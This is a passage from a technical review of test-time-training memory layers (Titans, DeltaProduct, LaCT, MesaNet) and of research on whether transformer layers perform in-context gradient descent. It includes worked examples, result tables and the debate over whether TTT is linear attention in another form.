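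Sun and colleagues then compared TTT layers with Mamba and a transformer at up to 1.3 billion parameters. On 2,000-token texts from a standard collection, TTT-Linear did about as well as both. On books of up to 32,000 tokens, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while those of the TTT layers kept improving. For the same amount of computation, TTT-MLP was worse than TTT-Linear on short texts and better on long ones, as expected if a larger memory helps only when there is enough to store. But TTT-MLP was slow in practice because it has to move so many weights in and out of memory. Linear layers have also improved since then. In a later comparison at 340 million parameters, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, measured a perplexity of 27.4 for TTT and 27.0 for Gated DeltaNet, whose state is only a matrix.

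### Momentum and forgetting in Titans

TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP use plain gradient descent, which engineers rarely use to train large networks. Titans, a family of models built around a neural-network memory, adds momentum and weight decay. Momentum means that each step also repeats part of the previous one. With U_t for the step, μ_t for the fraction repeated and α_t for the forgetting gate, the update is

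U_t = μ_t U_{t−1} − η_t ∇L_t(S_{t−1})

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + U_t

The network computes μ_t, η_t and α_t from the current token. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient a measure of surprise because it is large when the memory predicts the value badly. They add momentum because important but unsurprising tokens may follow a surprising event, and plain gradient descent would barely store those tokens.

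In a linear state, at least, momentum strengthens the memory of the surprising token, not of the tokens that follow it. The gradient at a token is an error multiplied by that token's key, so repeating the gradient writes to the same key again. Suppose μ = 0.5, there is no forgetting, and one token stores v exactly. If the following tokens have orthogonal keys and cause no errors, the state gains another v/2 under the first key, then v/4, and so on, until it returns almost 2v for that key. The later tokens add nothing to the state. The network can correct the overshoot with a smaller step size.

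Momentum nevertheless helped. Removing it raised perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0 and lowered accuracy on a long-document test from 92.7% to 87.1%. Removing the forgetting gate had a similar effect. Replacing the network with a matrix raised perplexity to 28.5 and lowered accuracy to 85.3%. Removing the short convolution, which is not part of the inner learner, raised perplexity to 28.7 but lowered accuracy by only about two points.

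The most striking result came from a needle-in-a-haystack test at 16,000 tokens, where the Titans memory without attention answered 80.6% of questions correctly, while TTT, Mamba-2 and DeltaNet answered none. Behrouz and colleagues did not include Gated DeltaNet, the most relevant competitor, in that test. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, reports that missing code and unspecified design choices made Titans hard to reproduce. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) object that the Titans comparisons used one outer learning rate for every model, which probably favours some designs over others.

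### Several steps per token in DeltaProduct

Another way to improve the optimizer is to let it take more steps. Repeating the delta rule on the same pair achieves little, however. For a key of length one, two steps with write strengths β₁ and β₂ multiply the old state by

(I − β₁kkᵀ)(I − β₂kkᵀ) = I − (β₁ + β₂ − β₁β₂)kkᵀ

which is what a single step of strength β₁ + β₂ − β₁β₂ would do. Two half-steps make one step of strength 0.75.

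DeltaProduct, from Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, therefore computes several different keys, values and write strengths from each token and takes one delta-rule step for each:

S_{t,j} = S_{t,j−1} + β_{t,j}(v_{t,j} − S_{t,j−1}k_{t,j})k_{t,j}ᵀ,  j = 1, …, n

The implementation makes the sequence n times longer, runs DeltaNet on it as usual, and keeps only every nth output. The running time grows in proportion to n. "More gradient steps per token" is slightly misleading, because each step has a new target. The method is closer to giving DeltaNet n tokens in place of one.

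The clearest gains are in tracking rearrangements of a list. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix I − βkkᵀ swaps two entries of the state. One step can make one swap, and two steps can rotate three items. In general, a layer with n steps per token can track rearrangements in which each token moves at most n + 1 items. Siems and colleagues found that one layer with two steps per token learned to track shuffles of three items, while models with one step per token needed three layers. The optimizer reading does not predict these gains because, as with parity, the steps do not lower the inner loss.

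### Fewer, larger steps in LaCT

In *Test-Time Training Done Right*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) use much larger chunks instead. They point out that TTT layers with small chunks often use less than 5% of a graphics processor's peak speed. Their design, LaCT (large-chunk test-time training), updates its state only once every 2,048 or 4,096 tokens in language models, which raises this to as much as 70%. Attention covers the most recent text, over a window as long as the chunk, so the state only has to store what lies further back.

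The state is a small network with three weight matrices. Because updates are rare, each one can be elaborate:

G = ∇_S Σ_{i in chunk} η_i L_i(S)

S ← normalize(S − Muon(G))

Muon is an optimizer for ordinary training that works on the gradient of a weight matrix. This gradient is a sum of products, each pairing an output direction with an input direction at some strength, and Muon sets all the strengths to about one. Suppose the state were a single matrix and a chunk contained one key-value pair a hundred times and another once, with orthogonal keys and orthogonal values. A plain gradient would write the first pair a hundred times more strongly, while Muon would write both about equally. LaCT also rescales the weights after each update, instead of using weight decay, to keep the state from growing. This makes it safe to use the dot-product loss, which has no minimum unless the weights are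 bounded.

At 760 million and 3 billion parameters, LaCT made better predictions late in long texts than DeltaNet and gated linear attention, which had the same attention window. Muon did better than momentum or plain gradient descent, and a nonlinear state did better than a larger linear one. But in the main comparison, LaCT's state was 18 times as large as DeltaNet's. When Zhang and colleagues gave LaCT a linear state the same size as gated linear attention's, LaCT did worse. They suggest this is because text has no natural chunks that would suit large updates. In a task that does have them, drawing a scene from a new angle given a set of photographs, their linear version beat Mamba-2 at equal state size.

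LaCT takes one training step per chunk of tokens rather than one per token. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), which builds on LaCT, notes that the last chunk of a text needs no update. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, a model reading 32,768 tokens therefore takes only 15 useful steps.

### The exact least-squares solution

A linear state does not need an iterative optimizer, because the best matrix has a formula. For the mesa-layer, the best S minimizes the total squared error plus a penalty of strength λ:

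½ Σ_{i≤t} ‖Sk_i − v_i‖² + (λ/2)‖S‖²

The gradient is Σ(Sk_i − v_i)k_iᵀ + λS. Setting it to zero and collecting the terms in S gives

S(Σ k_i k_iᵀ + λI) = Σ v_i k_iᵀ

S_t = G_t (H_t + λI)⁻¹,  with G_t = Σ_{i≤t} v_i k_iᵀ and H_t = Σ_{i≤t} k_i k_iᵀ

G_t is the state of linear attention, and H_t is the matrix of key overlaps that linear attention leaves out. In the two-pair example, with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 1 and 2, G is (2.2, 1.6) and

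H = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The formula then gives

S = (0.64 + 2.2λ, 1.12 + 1.6λ) / (0.64 + 2λ + λ²)

As λ goes to zero, this becomes (0.64, 1.12)/0.64 = (1, 1.75), the exact solution given earlier. As λ grows large, S approaches G/λ, so the layer turns into linear attention with its output divided by λ.

The layer can also update the solution token by token. Let P_t stand for (H_t + λI)⁻¹, starting from P_0 = I/λ. Each token adds k_t k_tᵀ to the matrix inside the inverse, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse without starting again:

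P_t = P_{t−1} − (P_{t−1}k_t)(P_{t−1}k_t)ᵀ / (1 + k_tᵀP_{t−1}k_t)

To find the new state, write G_t as G_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ. Since G_{t−1} = S_{t−1}P_{t−1}⁻¹ and P_{t−1}⁻¹ = P_t⁻¹ − k_t k_tᵀ,

S_t = [S_{t−1}(P_t⁻¹ − k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ] P_t

S_t = S_{t−1} + (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀP_t

The last line is the delta rule with k_tᵀP_t in place of β_t k_tᵀ, so the layer writes the same error in a different direction. In the example, the state after the first pair is (1, 0) when λ is tiny, and the error at the second key is 1.4, as it was for the delta rule. The delta rule writes that error along the whole second key, which changes the answer at the first key. The mesa-layer writes it along (0, 1.25), which has no component along the first key, so adding 1.4 × (0, 1.25) = (0, 1.75) leaves the first answer unchanged.

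Von Oswald and colleagues describe this as a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the total loss in each direction, whereas the delta rule uses only the slope. The mesa-layer's answer can also be computed without the recursion, by solving the whole problem again at every token. Because G_t and H_t are sums, the exact solution doesn't depend on the order in which the pairs arrive, while DeltaNet's state does.

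### MesaNet

Von Oswald and colleagues found two problems with the recursion used in the original mesa-layer. It has to run token by token, which made training at 400 million parameters about ten times slower. It also works poorly with forgetting, because if the layer shrinks H_t at every token, the inverse of H_t can grow without limit, and the penalty λ fades since it enters only at the start. Without forgetting gates, perplexity was about 23% worse.

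Their new version, MesaNet, stores G_t and H_t and never computes the inverse. With a forgetting gate α_t and a write strength β_t, the updates are

G_t = α_t G_{t−1} + β_t v_t k_tᵀ,  H_t = α_t H_{t−1} + β_t k_t k_tᵀ

To read from the memory, the layer solves (H_t + Λ)x = q_t for an adjusted query x and outputs G_t x. Λ is a diagonal matrix of learned penalties, one for each entry of the key. In the two-pair example without a penalty, the query (1, 0) becomes (1, −0.75), and its dot product with the linear-attention state (2.2, 1.6) is 2.2 − 1.2 = 1, the correct value.

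The layer finds x by the conjugate-gradient method, a standard way to solve such equations using only matrix-vector products. Write A for H_t + Λ. The method starts from a rough guess, each entry of the query divided by the matching diagonal entry of A. The residual r = q_t − Ax is what the guess still gets wrong, and it serves as the first search direction p. Each iteration then does the following:

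a = rᵀr / pᵀAp,  x ← x + a p

r′ = r − a A p,  p ← r′ + (r′ᵀr′ / rᵀr) p

after which r′ takes the place of r. The number a is the best distance to move along p, and the last formula picks a new direction that will not undo earlier progress. The solver stops when the residual has shrunk to a chosen fraction ε of its initial length, or after a maximum number of iterations. The product of H_t with p has the same form as a linear-attention read, so existing parallel algorithms can compute it for many tokens at once.

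These iterations are another kind of optimization step, one that runs within a single layer at a single token. They improve the query while the stored sums stay fixed. Engineers built the solver into the layer by hand, so outer training determines what problem it solves but not how it solves it.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with about one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. They used the same architecture around each memory layer and tuned the learning rate separately for each. Average perplexity over six collections of text was 14.05 for DeltaNet, 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet and 13.79 for MesaNet, about the same as the transformer's. The table shows percentage scores on groups of tests.

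| Tests | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that benefits from distant text | 43.9 | 44.8 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Reasoning that needs only nearby text | 51.6 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| Recall of facts from the text | 40.5 | 39.5 | 41.8 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words, given 100 examples | 7.9 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 7.0 |

The advantage is largest in recall and in learning from examples, where a better memory should help. But it is small considering that the layer replaces one gradient step with the exact solution, and the transformer is still more than ten points ahead in recall. The advantage is probably small in part because outer training already makes DeltaNet's keys overlap little, which leaves less interference for an exact solution to remove. MesaNet's solution also doesn't fit the stored pairs perfectly, because its penalties are at least 0.25. With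 a penalty of 0.25, the two-pair example returns about 0.99 and 1.60 instead of 1 and 2.

In the second row of the table, a transformer that could attend to only four tokens at a time scored 49.6% on those tests, so they hardly measure memory. Six of the eight tests in the average accuracies for Titans belong to this group, which makes those averages weak evidence about memory too.

MesaNet's gains require more computation at inference. Each solver iteration takes about as much arithmetic as a read from linear attention, so with the 30 iterations used in training, the layer does roughly 30 times as much arithmetic. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the solver needed only about nine iterations on average, and the results were equally good. In most layers, one or two heads needed more iterations as the text grew longer, while the others needed few. MesaNet also has to store H_t as well as G_t. It still generated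 text at a competitive speed, because moving data takes more time than arithmetic at that stage, but von Oswald and colleagues call the extra computation its biggest shortcoming.

An exact learner is also less flexible in some ways than an inexact one. Linear layers can track parity if their gates may be negative, but in a mesa-layer negative gates could leave the least-squares problem without a proper solution. Von Oswald and colleagues got a small MesaNet to solve parity by keeping λ at 49 or more, which in effect turns it back into linear attention, the less exact learner.

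### Training on the next token

All the layers so far learn to return values for keys, and the network itself produces both. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) replaces this inner task with next-token prediction, the task of the whole model. As the model reads, it predicts each next token and takes gradient steps on the error. The target is the token that actually follows, so it comes from outside the network, as it did in Adaline, where an operator set the target with a switch.

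The model is an ordinary transformer whose attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it updates the weights of some of its feed-forward blocks:

S ← S − η · (average of ∇ℓ_t(S) over the 1,000 tokens)

where ℓ_t is the next-token loss at the end of the network. The gradient travels back through the last quarter of the layers, and the feed-forward weights in all of them change together. A TTT layer, by contrast, has its own loss and its own state. To protect what the model learned in ordinary training, each of the updated layers also contains a second feed-forward block that stays fixed.

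Dynamic evaluation, an older method, continues to train a language model on the text it reads. Tandon and colleagues add outer training that prepares the starting weights S_0 for these updates. Ordinary training minimizes the average of ℓ_t(S_0), which ignores the updates. Their outer training instead minimizes the average of ℓ_t(S_{t−1}), the loss after the updates so far (in practice, after the latest chunk). They compared the two in a small transformer without attention, which can remember earlier tokens only through its weight updates. Updating the weights helped only slightly after ordinary training, but with outer training the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

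They also compared the two inner tasks at 760 million parameters. Attention over 8,000 tokens alone gave a next-token loss of 2.827. Adding LaCT-style layers that store key-value pairs lowered it to 2.818, and the full end-to-end method lowered it to 2.805. An intermediate version dropped the separate query and used the prediction for the key as the layer's output, which changed the loss by only 0.001. Most of the further improvement came from replacing the key-value loss with the next-token loss, so the choice of inner task mattered more here than adding a key-value memory. At 3 billion parameters, the end-to-end method kept its advantage over full attention up to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as texts grew longer. It also ran 2.7 times faster than full attention at 128,000 tokens.

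End-to-end training is the clearest case of a model that learns from the text it reads, because the inner loss is the model's real objective rather than a loss chosen afterwards to match an update formula. This does not show that DeltaNet or TTT-Linear learn in the same sense, since their inner targets are whatever W_V produces.

### Networks as nested optimizers

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to entire networks and the process that trains them. They view a model as a set of optimization problems, some inside others, each with its own data stream and update rate. A recurrent layer's state learns from tokens and changes with each one, while the permanent weights learn from the training data and stop changing when training ends. They also treat ordinary training as a form of in-context learning, with the whole training set as the context.

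The optimizers that train networks count as memories too, storing gradients in the way that a state stores key-value pairs. The momentum rule in Titans shows how this works. The update U_t = μU_{t−1} − η∇L_t is itself a gradient step of size one on the loss

η⟨U, ∇L_t⟩ + ((1 − μ)/2)‖U‖²

Apart from the constants, this is a dot-product loss with weight decay, the same kind that produces linear attention with a forgetting gate. Momentum is a simple additive memory for gradients, and one could replace it with a more capable memory, such as a delta rule or a small network. Behrouz and colleagues design new optimizers along these lines, as well as a model called Hope, whose feed-forward blocks update at several rates. They report promising results in language modelling, long-document tasks and continual learning, where a model must learn new things without forgetting what it already knows.

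Interpreting a network's updates as gradient descent is useful for designing new layers, but it is hard to test as a claim about what networks are, because any additive update is a gradient step on a suitable dot-product loss. The interpretation therefore fits every network with additive updates equally well, and investigators cannot use it to determine whether a particular one is learning from its input.

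## The view that each layer is an optimization step

DeltaNet and Titans optimize across tokens, updating a memory as they read the text. The view that optimization happens across layers instead came from work on in-context learning, in which a transformer given a few worked examples of a task in its input often handles the next case correctly, without any change to its permanent weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2023) proposed that a trained transformer does this by running gradient descent on the examples as they pass through its layers. In this view, each layer takes one step to improve a model that the network does not store anywhere.

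### A gradient step that changes data instead of weights

Take examples with inputs u_i and targets y_i, and a linear model Φ that predicts Φu_i. The squared error and one batch step on it are

L(Φ) = ½ Σ_i ‖Φu_i − y_i‖²

ΔΦ = −η Σ_i (Φu_i − y_i) u_iᵀ

After the step, the error on example i is

(Φ + ΔΦ)u_i − y_i = Φu_i − (y_i − ΔΦu_i)

The right-hand side is the error of the old model on a shifted target. A learner can therefore keep Φ fixed and subtract ΔΦu_i from the i-th target instead. The errors are the same, and because the next gradient depends only on the errors and the inputs, the learner can repeat this for any number of steps.

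This suits a transformer, whose layers add to the vector at each token. Suppose each example is one token (u_i, y_i), with an input part and a target part, and the test token is (u, 0). If Φ starts at zero, a layer that subtracts ΔΦ times the input part from the target part of every token leaves the remaining error, y_i − ΔΦu_i, in each example. In the test token it leaves −ΔΦu, which is the new prediction with its sign reversed. A fixed matrix at the end of the network can correct the sign.

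Φ is therefore implicit. It is not one of the network's parameters, and no layer has to represent it explicitly. The activations hold only the current prediction or remaining error that Φ would give at each token, and these values change from layer to layer as they would if Φ were being trained.

### Proposition 1: one layer as one batch step

A language model has to predict the next token at every position, so it has no separate test case. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) extended the construction to this setting. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that arises inside a network through ordinary training. The mesa-layer described earlier comes from the same work.

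Let the sequence be u_1, u_2, and so on, and let Φ predict each vector from the one before it. At position t, the loss covers all the transitions seen so far:

L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ_{i=2}^{t} ‖u_i − Φu_{i−1}‖²

Proposition 1 assumes that every token has three parts, the current prediction, the current observation and the previous observation:

e_t = [Φ_0u_t, u_t, u_{t−1}]

A linear attention layer adds P Σ_{i≤t} v_i (k_iᵀq_t) to each token, where P is a fixed matrix that carries the result back to the residual stream. The proposition specifies two products of the layer's matrices. Each entry below is a block:

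P W_V = [0, ηI, −ηΦ_0; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0]

W_Kᵀ W_Q = [0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0; 0, I, 0]

To check what the layer does, start with the scores. The second product moves u_t into the third slot, where it meets the previous observation stored in token i:

k_iᵀq_t = e_iᵀ [0, 0, u_t] = u_{i−1}ᵀu_t

The first product turns token i into the error of the starting model on the transition from u_{i−1} to u_i:

P v_i = [η(u_i − Φ_0u_{i−1}), 0, 0]

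Multiplying the two and summing over the tokens up to t (with u_0 set to zero) gives the change in the first slot:

η Σ_{i≤t} (u_i − Φ_0u_{i−1}) u_{i−1}ᵀu_t = −η∇L_t(Φ_0) u_t

The layer changes the slot's contents from Φ_0u_t to (Φ_0 − η∇L_t(Φ_0))u_t, which is the prediction of a model that has taken one batch gradient step on L_t. The layer uses the same matrices at every position, and the causal mask excludes later tokens from each position's sum, so the layer computes a step on each position's own loss in parallel.

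Suppose the sequence is 1, 0.5, 0.25, with Φ_0 = 0 and η = 0.8. Position 2 can use one transition. Its step gives Φ = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it predicts 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, while the true next number is 0.25. Position 3 can use two transitions, and its step gives Φ = 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.5. It predicts 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, which continues the halving exactly. Position 3 starts from Φ_0 again, whereas an online learner would start from the 0.4 reached at position 2.

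### Proposition 2: further layers correct the input

A single batch gradient step doesn't account for how the inputs overlap, so it usually leaves the model far from the best one. Stacking layers built as in Proposition 1 doesn't give several ordinary gradient steps, because the causal mask biases the later steps. In Proposition 2, all the layers but the last instead transform the input.

With a penalty (λ/2)‖Φ‖² added to the loss, the mesa-layer's formula gives the exact prediction at position t:

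(Σ_{i≤t} u_i u_{i−1}ᵀ) (H_t + λI)⁻¹ u_t,  with H_t = Σ_{i≤t} u_{i−1} u_{i−1}ᵀ

The first factor is the model after one batch gradient step of size one, starting from zero. So if earlier layers can replace u_t with the corrected input (H_t + λI)⁻¹u_t, a final layer of the kind in Proposition 1 will output the exact answer. Here an ordinary stack of linear attention layers makes this correction, with one iteration per layer, while MesaNet makes it with a solver inside a single layer.

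Let z be the current estimate of the corrected input, starting at u_t. The simplest iteration, named after Richardson, moves z by a multiple a of what it still gets wrong:

z ← z + a (u_t − (H_t + λI) z)

The only hard part to compute is H_t z, which equals Σ u_{i−1}(u_{i−1}ᵀz). This is a linear attention read with u_{i−1} as both key and value and z as the query. The remaining operations only scale and add vectors already in the residual stream. A Chebyshev variant adds a momentum term and converges faster. The approximation improves with the number of layers and becomes exact in the limit.

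The two pairs from the earlier examples show the correction at work. The inputs are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the targets are 1 and 2, there is no penalty, and the model must answer for (1, 0), so the correct output is 1. With a = 1, the output after zero, one, two, three and four corrections is

2.2, 0.64, 1.43, 0.87, 1.16

These numbers are also exactly the predictions after one, two, three, four and five batch gradient steps of size one. For a constant step size, correcting the input K times and then reading the prediction gives the same output as training Φ for K + 1 steps. It is therefore reasonable to call these layers optimization steps, even though they change the input and the prediction is made only at the end.

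Outer training can also give each layer its own step size. With a = 0.625 in the first correction and a = 2.5 in the second, the outputs are 2.2, 1.225 and then exactly 1. These step sizes suit this pair of inputs. Training can only find step sizes that suit the typical sequence, so the benefit depends on how similar the sequences are.

### Single layers after training

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on random regression problems. Each sequence contained ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs, and its targets came from a new random linear rule, so the layer could not memorize the answer. They compared the layer with one gradient step from zero, using the step size that worked best on average.

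On 10,000 new problems, the trained layer and the gradient step had the same loss and gave almost the same predictions. Two different computations could still agree this closely, so the researchers ran three more tests. They averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for a rescaling that has no effect on the output, and the loss stayed the same. They fed in inputs larger than any in training, and both methods got worse in the same way. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, damping each update, and its loss fell just as it did for repeated gradient steps. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues found an equally close match on sequences, once the gradient step used a learned starting model Φ_0 as well as a learned step size.

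Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that such a layer can do no better. Their problems have n examples with d-dimensional inputs. The entries of the inputs and of the true weights are independent standard normal numbers, and the targets contain noise of variance σ². Among all single linear attention layers with one head, the one with the lowest expected error outputs ηgᵀu for a test input u, where

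g = Σ_i y_i u_i

This is one gradient step from zero. The proof first rewrites the expected error as a constant plus the average squared distance between the weights the layer effectively applies and ŵ, the regularized least-squares solution, which is the best possible predictor here. A single linear layer cannot reach ŵ, because that takes a matrix inverse. Since the data favour no direction, the closest it can come is a multiple of g, and the best multiple is

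η = E[ŵᵀg] / E[gᵀg]

where E stands for the average over problems. Working out the two averages gives η = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²). With ten examples in ten dimensions and negligible noise, η is 1/21, and the step removes only about 48% of the squared error that remains when one predicts zero. The exact solution would remove practically all of it. One step is optimal only for this very restricted architecture.

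The theorem describes the best weights but does not show that training reaches them. Mahankali and colleagues cite a concurrent proof by Zhang and coauthors that an idealized, continuous form of training does reach them. They also show that if the inputs spread further in some directions than in others, the best layer takes a gradient descent step that compensates for the average spread. If a random neural network produces the targets, so that no linear model fits them, the best layer still takes one step of gradient descent on linear regression.

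That last result suggests that training in the single-layer experiments only determined which keys and values the layer used, namely the task's inputs and targets. The layer did not have to learn gradient descent, because any linear attention layer takes one batch step from zero on its own keys and values. Stronger evidence of a learned optimizer has to come from networks with several layers.

### Linear networks with several layers

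Trained networks of two and five linear attention layers did better than two and five steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues could account for the difference with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step:

u_j ← (I − γ Σ_i u_i u_iᵀ) u_j

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest, so a single step size suits all directions better. It is a crude form of the correction in Proposition 2. With one η and one γ per layer, ten numbers in all, GD++ almost perfectly matched the five-layer network's predictions, including on problems unlike those in training. But averaging the network's weights with the constructed ones now raised the loss. For five layers, the evidence is therefore stronger that the network's outputs match those of GD++ than that its weights produce them in the same way.

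Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained a six-layer network to predict the next observation of a simulated system, then examined its internals. In this system, each vector is a rotation or reflection of the previous one, plus noise. The rotation or reflection was chosen at random for each sequence, so the network had to infer it from the sequence itself. Each token already contained the current and previous observations side by side.

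After training, the products of the weight matrices consisted of blocks, each close to a multiple of the identity. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced every block with its average multiple, which left 16 numbers per head where the network had 3,200 parameters, and the compressed network reached practically the same loss. Such regular weights are hard to reconcile with a loose collection of statistical tricks, but they do not by themselves show that the network implements an optimizer. The researchers concede that the compressed formula is convoluted and that they could not connect it exactly to Proposition 2.

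They therefore trained probes, which are simple linear decoders, to recover two quantities from the network's activations. The first was the next observation, which the activations should approach gradually if each layer improves the prediction. The second was the corrected input (H_t + λI)⁻¹u_t. Both probes were more accurate at later layers and later positions. The first result is weak evidence, since almost any network that predicts well will contain more of the answer in its later layers. The second is more specific, because the corrected input would be surprising to find in a network that does not use something like Proposition 2. However, a probe can recover a quantity that the network never uses.

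The researchers also made a comparison that does not depend on decoding. They ran k steps of the Proposition 2 algorithm, with settings chosen to predict as well as possible, and its loss was almost the same as that of a trained k-layer network at every position in the sequence. The agreement is impressive because the settings were not chosen to imitate the network, but two efficient methods for the same problem can have similar losses and still work differently.

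### Standard transformers

The networks so far had no softmax and received their tokens in a convenient format. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues repeated the analysis on standard transformers with softmax attention, feed-forward blocks and one observation per token. Such a network has to pair each observation with the previous one before it can learn from the transition. The first attention layer evidently does this, since a probe could recover the previous observation from its output almost perfectly, but not earlier ones. When the observations revealed only part of the system's state, so that a good prediction needed a longer history, the first layer combined several past observations.

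The later layers behaved almost linearly. The researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear attention layer trained to imitate it. For sequences of high-dimensional vectors, the loss hardly changed unless they replaced the first layer, which needs softmax's sharp selection to copy a single token. The probes for the next observation and the corrected input again improved with depth. As the sequence went on, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the Proposition 2 algorithm.

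However, layers and steps do not correspond one-to-one. If the first layer pairs observations, a seven-layer transformer has only six attention layers left for seven steps. In the earlier regression experiments, a two-layer network that had to do its own pairing matched one gradient step, not two. Several components of the larger transformers, including their feed-forward blocks, could account for the extra step, but the loss curves can't show which component does what.

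The feed-forward blocks matter more when the system is nonlinear. The activations after the early feed-forward blocks came to contain the nonlinear features used in the simulated system, and the later layers could then fit a linear model to those features. The theory therefore applies much more broadly, since a linear model on learned features can represent much more than one on raw inputs.

A rival account of in-context learning relies on induction heads, attention circuits that find the earlier token most similar to the current one and predict whatever followed it. Both accounts begin by pairing each token with its predecessor, but induction heads then retrieve a match, whereas in the optimizer account the network fits a model. In the simulated systems, retrieval became less accurate as the number of dimensions grew, because close matches became rare, while least squares was barely affected.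 This result and the nearly linear later layers favour fitting over retrieval for these tasks. Retrieval may be much more useful for text, which repeats itself far more than random rotations do.

The optimizer account also explains why the transformers' predictions on regression problems got worse before they improved. The researchers had trained the transformers on simulated systems, then gave them regression problems written as an input, its target, the next input, its target and so on. The first layer pairs every token with the one before it, so the training set it builds also contains false pairs, in which a target is used to predict the next, unrelated input. Exact least squares on the same flawed pairs had a similar error curve, including the initial rise.

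Not every transformer trained on such problems behaves like a general solver. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems with twenty equations and five unknowns. Its accuracy collapsed when the distribution of the targets changed, while gradient descent was unaffected. A linear attention layer that takes its keys from the inputs and its values from the targets automatically handles one such change, a rescaling of the targets, because its output scales by the same factor. Softmax transformers with normalization are not guaranteed to scale this way.

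A transformer's weights can also implement algorithms other than gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer that outputs the least-squares estimate directly, and describes the evidence that training leads transformers to implement gradient descent as "still unclear".

### From simulated systems to language models

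All the positive results come from small networks trained on regression problems or simulated systems, where a linear model, sometimes on suitable features, is the right one to fit. Text has no known equivalent of the matrix Φ. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of what large transformers do, and the later work also leaves open whether the results extend to other settings.

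Researchers dispute whether language models do anything similar. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the experiments train networks specifically to learn from examples, and that the constructions need weight matrices made up almost entirely of zeros, unlike those of real models. They also gave the language model LLaMa-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders. Its outputs varied with the order, although a batch gradient step does not depend on order, and they varied more than those of copies fine-tuned on the examples one at a time. But fine-tuning changes a model's real weights, while the hypothesis concerns an implicit model, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network where one might be. Apparent similarities between in-context learning and gradient descent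 are also inconclusive. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) reports that untrained models scored at least as high as trained ones on measures meant to show the resemblance. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for an error signal inside Llama models. A learner driven by errors should adapt more to a surprising sentence than to an expected one, and their earlier work had found this pattern in how language models choose between "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". They took activations from models that had processed such sentences and added them to the activations for new sentences. From about layer 15 of 40, this pushed the model towards the construction in the earlier sentence, and the activations contained an error-like signal that the researchers could edit with predictable effects. Without editing, however,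 surprising sentences did not have the larger effect. The models evidently represent something like an error, but the experiment did not find an update rule that uses it or test whether successive layers take successive steps.

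## The view that the inner training is linear attention in another form

The readings across positions and across depth both use gradient descent to explain what a network does with its input. Liu and colleagues reject that explanation for TTT layers that store values under keys. They argue that such a layer mixes tokens as linear attention does, using keys, values and queries from a more elaborate calculation, and that it does not memorize anything by training. In a summary for general readers, they call the picture of a temporary memory only "incomplete". NVIDIA, with which all five researchers are affiliated, goes further and calls TTT "fundamentally a form of linear attention".

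Linear attention is also a kind of memory, since it stores values under keys, as Kohonen's matrix did in 1972. If a TTT layer turned out to be linear attention, it would still have a memory, but its updates would not depend on what was already stored. The disagreement is about whether these layers correct their own errors as they process tokens, and whether it helps to train a network as the state instead of adding to a matrix.

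### Four observations on LaCT and ViTTT

Liu and colleagues tested two designs, both of which use the dot-product loss. They tested the first, LaCT, in a language model with 760 million parameters and in a smaller model that draws a scene from new viewpoints. The second, ViTTT, is an image classifier whose state is a small gated network and a convolution, a filter that combines neighbouring positions.

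They increased only the number of gradient steps per update in trained models. The inner loss usually fell, but the language model's predictions and the rendered scenes got steadily worse. They argue that if the layer worked by memorizing key-value pairs, fitting the pairs better should help, or at least do no harm.

A dot-product loss has no minimum, however, so a lower loss does not mean more accurate recall. In plain linear attention, a second step on the same key-value pair would add the same update again. LaCT's weight normalization limits this growth, but extra steps probably still favour the current chunk over what the state held before. Outer training had also fitted the permanent weights to a single inner step. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between training with one step and running with more, which would also harm a genuine memory.

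They trained new models from scratch for two further tests. In one, every inner step goes up the gradient, raising the inner loss. In the other, the layer reads its state with the token's key instead of its query. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better in the other two columns.

| Model | Language, perplexity | New views, accuracy in decibels | Image classification, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
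| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

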